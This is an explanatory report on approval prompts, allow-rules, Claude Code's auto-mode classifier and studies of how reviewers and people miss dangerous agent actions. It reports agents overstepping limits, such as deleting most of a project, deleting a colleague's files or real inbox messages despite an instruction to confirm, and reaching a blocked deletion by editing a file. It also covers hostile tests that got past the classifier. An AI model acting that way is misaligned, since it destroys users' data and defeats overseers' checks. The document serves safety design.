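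Even alert people had trouble spotting a dangerous command that looked ordinary. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. But they approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log displayed the script just above the prompt, but about two-thirds of players either didn't read it or didn't understand it.

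Suspicion also led players to block harmless actions, including one change of settings that they blocked 59% of the time. Some players who caught every threat did so partly by refusing almost everything, and nobody would use an agent that way for long.

### Rules that stop the questions

Many users turn off some of the prompts. In Claude Code, they can create an allow-rule, which tells the agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one such rule for Bash, the program that runs terminal commands. This share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

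Many of these rules allow far more than the people who set them may realise. Anthropic says that 5% of users have rules that allow any command, and that another 43% have rules that allow any command that starts a general-purpose programming language such as Python. (It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules.) A Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data to a stranger, so a rule that allows Python is in practice almost equivalent to one that allows everything, though it sounds narrower.

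According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for Bash commands or used the mode that bypasses permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

The prompts themselves encourage this. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt shows a long, cryptic command and offers an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Choosing that option would let the agent edit other files with the same command later. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, notes that options to always allow something reduce fatigue but quietly expand what the agent may do without asking.

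Once a person sets an allow-rule, they no longer decide on the actions it covers. The developer in the worked example missed both dangerous requests but had a chance to see them. With a broad allow-rule, neither request would have appeared.

### What the file-damage reports add

The study by Zhong and colleagues of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files gives some idea of the consequences. User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to act without asking. The other 25 involved the uninformative prompts described in the previous section, as did a few of the 80.

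In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so that the agent could clear up some duplicates. The user had a good reason to turn the protection off, but it stayed off after that job was done, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These counts can't show how often agents damage files, or whether users who approve each action are safer, because people tend to report disasters and nobody knows how many sessions ended without one. Only 158 of the 290 reports were confirmed incidents. The rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Software was also blamed more often than people. The program around the model was a factor in 218 reports, and the model itself in 168.

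Zhong and colleagues say that the users in the 80 cases would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in each session, so it would be unfair to treat these cases simply as carelessness. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly that companies leave almost all the work of oversight to users without giving them the tools to do it well, and that long use of automated systems can also weaken the skills that oversight requires. Their paper is a position paper, not an experiment, but the figures on allow-rules fit its argument.

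### Would a fingerprint change this?

The evidence above comes mainly from coding prompts and other requests that people answer with a click or a key press. None of the studies measured how people respond when an agent's request requires a fingerprint. Logins approved with a fingerprint could differ in several ways, some of them encouraging.

The clearest advantage is that login requests should be much rarer. The traveller's flight change needs two logins, while a developer may see 50 prompts in one session. If attention recovers between requests, as the research on warnings suggests, the traveller may never reach the point where the testers' performance fell to 5%. But the testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early on, so fewer prompts won't fully solve the problem.

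A login request is also easier to understand than a terminal command. Most people can tell their airline from their bank, but the traveller could still approve a second request for her email without noticing the problem, as in the earlier example of a compromised Claude app.

The extra effort of using a fingerprint may not help much. The closest evidence is Akhawe and Felt's data on browser warnings. Chrome's warnings about malware and fake login pages took two clicks to get past, and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users continued more often. Firefox's warning about a site's identity took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, when they see a warning, and that extra steps don't lead them to reconsider. They didn't design the study to test this, and they note that a more difficult step might have a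 stronger effect.

Touching a fingerprint sensor is easy, and many people already do it dozens of times a day to unlock a phone or laptop. Out of habit, they may touch the sensor whenever the fingerprint symbol appears, approving an agent's request before reading it. But they might take a fingerprint check more seriously than a button if they associate it with payments.

A fingerprint does prevent some of the shortcuts described above. An agent can't supply one by clicking on a page, and a person who must touch the sensor for every request can't switch the requests off with a broad rule. But not every product requires approval each time. 1Password says that its Claude integration has no standing approvals, whereas Chrome can remember that the user has allowed automatic sign-in on a site. If a vault asked for a fingerprint too often, its users would probably demand an option like Chrome's.

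Researchers could test this directly by adapting Anthropic's experiment. They could ask people to supervise an agent through a series of ordinary tasks. Half the people would approve logins with a click and half with a fingerprint. Late in the session, one prompt would name an account that the task didn't need. The researchers would then compare the share of people in each group who noticed.

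## Asking less often: standing rules and automated review

People read the first few approval prompts more carefully than the fiftieth, so an obvious remedy is to show them fewer. The two main ways to do this are to let the user write standing rules, such as "never delete anything", and to have a second model review the agent's actions and involve the user only when something looks wrong.

### Three ways to supervise the same day

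Yan compared both methods with approving every action. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, including buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the person's private messages.

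One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had already sorted the actions into those that could run and those that needed a person's decision. It couldn't refuse anything itself, and it referred all seven overreaching actions and three necessary ones to people in the group. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

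| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |

The people who wrote rules had the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people who used automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

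The rules also saved little time. Compared with approving every action, the adjusted saving was 12.9 seconds, with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost. The saving might grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once.

Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers later than everyone else, so assignment to rule-writing wasn't fully random. The gap was similar among people in the original random groups, but only 16 of them wrote rules.

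### Why the rules protected less

Most of the rules didn't decide anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The seven overreaching actions came up 245 times in this group, with these results:

| The person's rule | Overreaching actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, after the person approved | 66, after the person refused |
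| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Careless "allow" rules therefore explain only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. People approved the other 133 by hand.

People who wrote standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% for people asked to review every action and 46.1% for people with automated review. Selection may explain some of this gap, because people who had forbidden a category of action never saw prompts for it, and they might have refused those prompts. But it can't explain all of it, because 60.4% of all overreaching actions in the rules group ran, even counting those the rules blocked.

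Yan's data can't show why people who had written rules were more willing to approve. They may have felt the rules already protected them and treated the remaining prompts as a formality. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control, so this feeling was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

The private information category is the clearest example. Both actions in it were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything legitimate. Only 10 of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages. Choosing "ask" was reasonable, since nobody knew in advance what the assistant would try to do, but it put off the decision until the assistant was already requesting access.

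In other categories, no single rule would have worked. The spending category covered both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so "allow" would have permitted too much and "never" would have blocked the ride. In total, "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. Yan suggests that software could learn narrower rules from repeated decisions, for example by offering to always allow messages to a particular person. For actions that are easy to undo, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

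A rule about consequences also needs software that can recognise them. Yan built a separate classifier that labels an agent's tools by what they can do, and tested it on 120 tools. A "never" rule based on its labels would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others.

The study involved no attackers. The assistant overreached by itself, and every prompt described the action accurately. The results may therefore be weak evidence about cases where an injected instruction makes a harmful action look like part of the task.

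### What Claude's auto mode checks

Claude Code's auto mode goes further than the automated review in Yan's study because it can block actions itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview on 24 March, and it became generally available on 10 July. Anthropic made it the default on several plans from 14 August. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week it would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, so it now matters to people who never write code.

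According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, each action goes through these steps, with a few exceptions, until one of them settles it:

1. The software applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode sets aside very broad allow rules, such as the ones for Python described in the previous section.
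2. Actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the project, run without review.
3. A classifier, which is a second model, judges everything else, including most terminal commands and requests to outside services.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so an injection in them can't influence it directly. A separate filter scans those pages and files and warns the agent if something looks like an injection. To succeed, an attack has to fool the agent despite the filter and then produce an action the classifier judges consistent with the user's request.

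The classifier works in two stages to save time and money. A fast check gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking, and a slower check reconsiders any action the first one flags. In Anthropic's tests from March, the fast check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%. But adding it also raised the share of actions wrongly let through from 6.6% to 17%, in a test on 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. The classifier has since moved to a newer model.

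In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

### When it blocks and when it asks

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data outside the project. In the browser, it also blocks actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to another site. Claude then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user.

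After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Approving the action in the prompt starts auto mode again. If the classifier gives no answer, the software blocks the action.

Prompts that appear only after repeated blocks should be rare enough for people to notice them. But they concern actions that the classifier has just judged dangerous, and the 1,053 testers in the previous section approved most dangerous commands. Anthropic partly addresses this with what it calls hard denies. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

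### Evidence from real sessions and hostile tests

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

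This is encouraging because the users had real projects to lose. But it doesn't show that auto mode reduced harm by more than half. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced or had safer work to do. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions:

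| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions flagged (invented) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm (Anthropic's figures) | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 72 |

In this example, auto mode would have the better percentage but result in slightly more harm. The real flagging rates may be very different, but Anthropic didn't publish them, so readers can't rule out this outcome.

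Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, tested the classifier with attacks designed to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks, which could have exaggerated the improvement. But the strengthening seems to work on new attacks too, because on a separate set that Anthropic hadn't seen, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The 7% comes from deliberately hostile tests, so it isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

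### Outside tests with unclear instructions

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates by giving agents ambiguous tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the limits weren't. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier doesn't review edits to project files, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. An agent that couldn't delete something with a command sometimes got the same result by editing a file. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the actions that went too far among those it did review.

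Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different. Their test shows what happens when the user's limits are unclear, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same requests to test the automated reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approves. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%. The reviewers also blocked between 10% and 37% of permitted actions, and the tests found no clear evidence that the reviewers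 could tell permitted actions from unauthorized ones.

The reviewers had little chance of avoiding these poor results. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful person with the same information might have approved many of them too.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

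| Reviewer | Excessive actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(Claude Code's starting figure is 67% here instead of 54% because its reviewer doesn't always give the same answer. On three occasions it approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.)

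One sentence reduced both kinds of error, which making the reviewer stricter or more lenient can't do. Using a more capable model instead didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. It did for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software treats a refusal as a block.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an excessive action in 384 attempts. This was a favourable test, because nobody was attacking the agents and the researchers took the limits from the answer key, whereas a real user would forget some of them.

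Clear limits can still fail if the reviewer lacks information about what an action affects. A command to cancel a job may give only its number, while the owner's name appears in a list that the agent read earlier. In a version of the test with clear limits, reviewers missed 60% of the job cancellations that went too far when they couldn't see that list, and 4% when they could. Anthropic hides such lists from Claude Code's reviewer to keep injections out. Either choice is defensible, since showing the lists exposes the reviewer to injections and hiding them can make it miss actions that go too far.

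*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem, described earlier, of commands that look routine but run harmful code. Its program, Caper, runs each command in an isolated environment, has a model review what the command did, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. When the researchers hid harmful code inside a project's own tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode with a different classifier model, so the comparison doesn't measure Anthropic's product. Caper also cuts the environment off from the network, because it can't undo anything that leaves the computer.

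### Which steps of the flight change need a person

Yan's participants avoided firm rules for situations they couldn't foresee. Limits for a single task should be easier to write, because the user knows the task. The traveller could ask her agent to "move my Thursday flight to Friday, spend no more than €100 and change nothing else". These limits would help the agent and any reviewer, and leave only a few decisions for her.

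| Step | How to handle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing flights, opening menus and choosing dates | Let it run | Mistakes cost almost nothing before she confirms |
| Searching the inbox for the booking reference | Software review | The agent may read a stranger's text or open unrelated messages |
| Filling in the change form | Software review | She can still correct it, but the details determine what happens next |
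| Signing in to her email and the airline | Presence check for each login | Each one opens an account |
| Giving up the Thursday seat | Presence check | She may not get it back |
| Paying €84.00 | Presence check | Money leaves her account |
| Changing her contact address or password | Fixed rule: never | The task doesn't require it, and it could cost her the account |

This gives four presence checks, or three if the airline combines the change and the payment in one confirmation. The right number depends on the booking. If the ticket allows free changes, giving up the Thursday seat doesn't need its own check.

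A rough calculation shows why menu choices don't need a confirmation prompt. Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong and a wrong payment costs €300. If people catch 17% of the wrong ones, as the testers did early in a session, each check saves an average of 300 ÷ 500 × 0.17, or about €0.10. At ten seconds per check, that is around €37 an hour. If a wrong menu choice costs €1 to fix and the odds are the same, checking menu choices saves only about €0.12 an hour. The extra prompts also make the important ones less effective. If they reduced the catch rate to 5%, as happened late in the testers' sessions, each payment check would save only €0.03.

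Anthropic's browser agent already follows part of this plan. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes an automatic mode in which software reviews each action, which is the default in one version of the browser's side panel. In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission before it enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The guide also lists purchases among the actions Claude may never take, so the traveller would have to pay the airline herself. But it doesn't list giving up a seat that she can't get back, so in automatic mode that step could go ahead after only a software review.

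Some companies that use auto mode keep similar exceptions. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three of Anthropic's customers for *Running auto mode in production*. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. At Garner Health, a manager set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the feature, so the exceptions are stronger evidence than the praise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

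The remaining checks also have to be informative, like the better approval screens Hossain and colleagues tested. Three or four prompts showing only "Claude wants to continue" would waste the attention the other steps saved.

### When one reviewer fails for everyone

Automated review creates a risk that individual approval doesn't, because many users can depend on the same model. By default, Claude Code sends all its classifier requests to Claude Sonnet 5. If an attacker finds an action that this model wrongly approves, the same action may work against many users.

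Suppose 1,000 users each face the same attack, and reviewers miss 7% of attacks of this kind.

| | Separate reviewers who make independent mistakes | One reviewer who always gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of victims | 70 | 70 |
| Typical result | Between about 54 and 86 victims | No victims 93% of the time, 1,000 victims 7% of the time |

The averages match only if the attacker chooses an attack at random. An attacker who tests attacks on a private account first can pick one from the 7%. Actual results are less extreme than the second column, because users give different instructions and the classifier can judge the same action differently from one run to the next. People's mistakes aren't fully independent either, as the browser game in the previous section showed.

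A shared reviewer is also easier to repair. After the Apollo tests, Anthropic could strengthen the classifier for everyone, whereas no company can make all its customers more attentive. Anthropic can also turn off auto mode from its servers, so that new sessions start with manual approval. These measures help once somebody has noticed the problem.

The best answer to the objection is to put fixed limits outside the model, so that they hold even when the agent and its reviewer are both wrong. Willison similarly prefers to keep coding agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary part of running a project's tests.

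For the traveller, such limits could cover three things:

- An amount, such as €100, which she could set in a signed mandate or through a spending limit on her card. If the reviewer failed for 1,000 people with this limit, each would lose at most €100.
- The sites that the agent may visit. Administrators of company accounts can already give Claude in Chrome a list of permitted or forbidden sites.
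- The data it can reach, for example through the separate mailbox suggested earlier. Gusto does something comparable by sending its agents' requests to outside tools through a proxy that narrows their permissions before auto mode judges anything.

As with a signed mandate, the agent could still make a bad purchase within these limits.

A limit that exists only as an instruction to the agent is weaker. Models usually follow such instructions. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, only 2 of 600 cases involved a model going ahead without the approval that a standing policy required. But Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's classifier can lose a limit stated in conversation when the software shortens a long session to save space.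 It advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

Even a deny rule works only if it matches the action it forbids. Claude Code's rules match commands as written, and according to the documentation, in one configuration Claude can run commands in forms the rules don't match. A spending limit at the bank avoids this problem because it applies to the payment, however the agent makes it.
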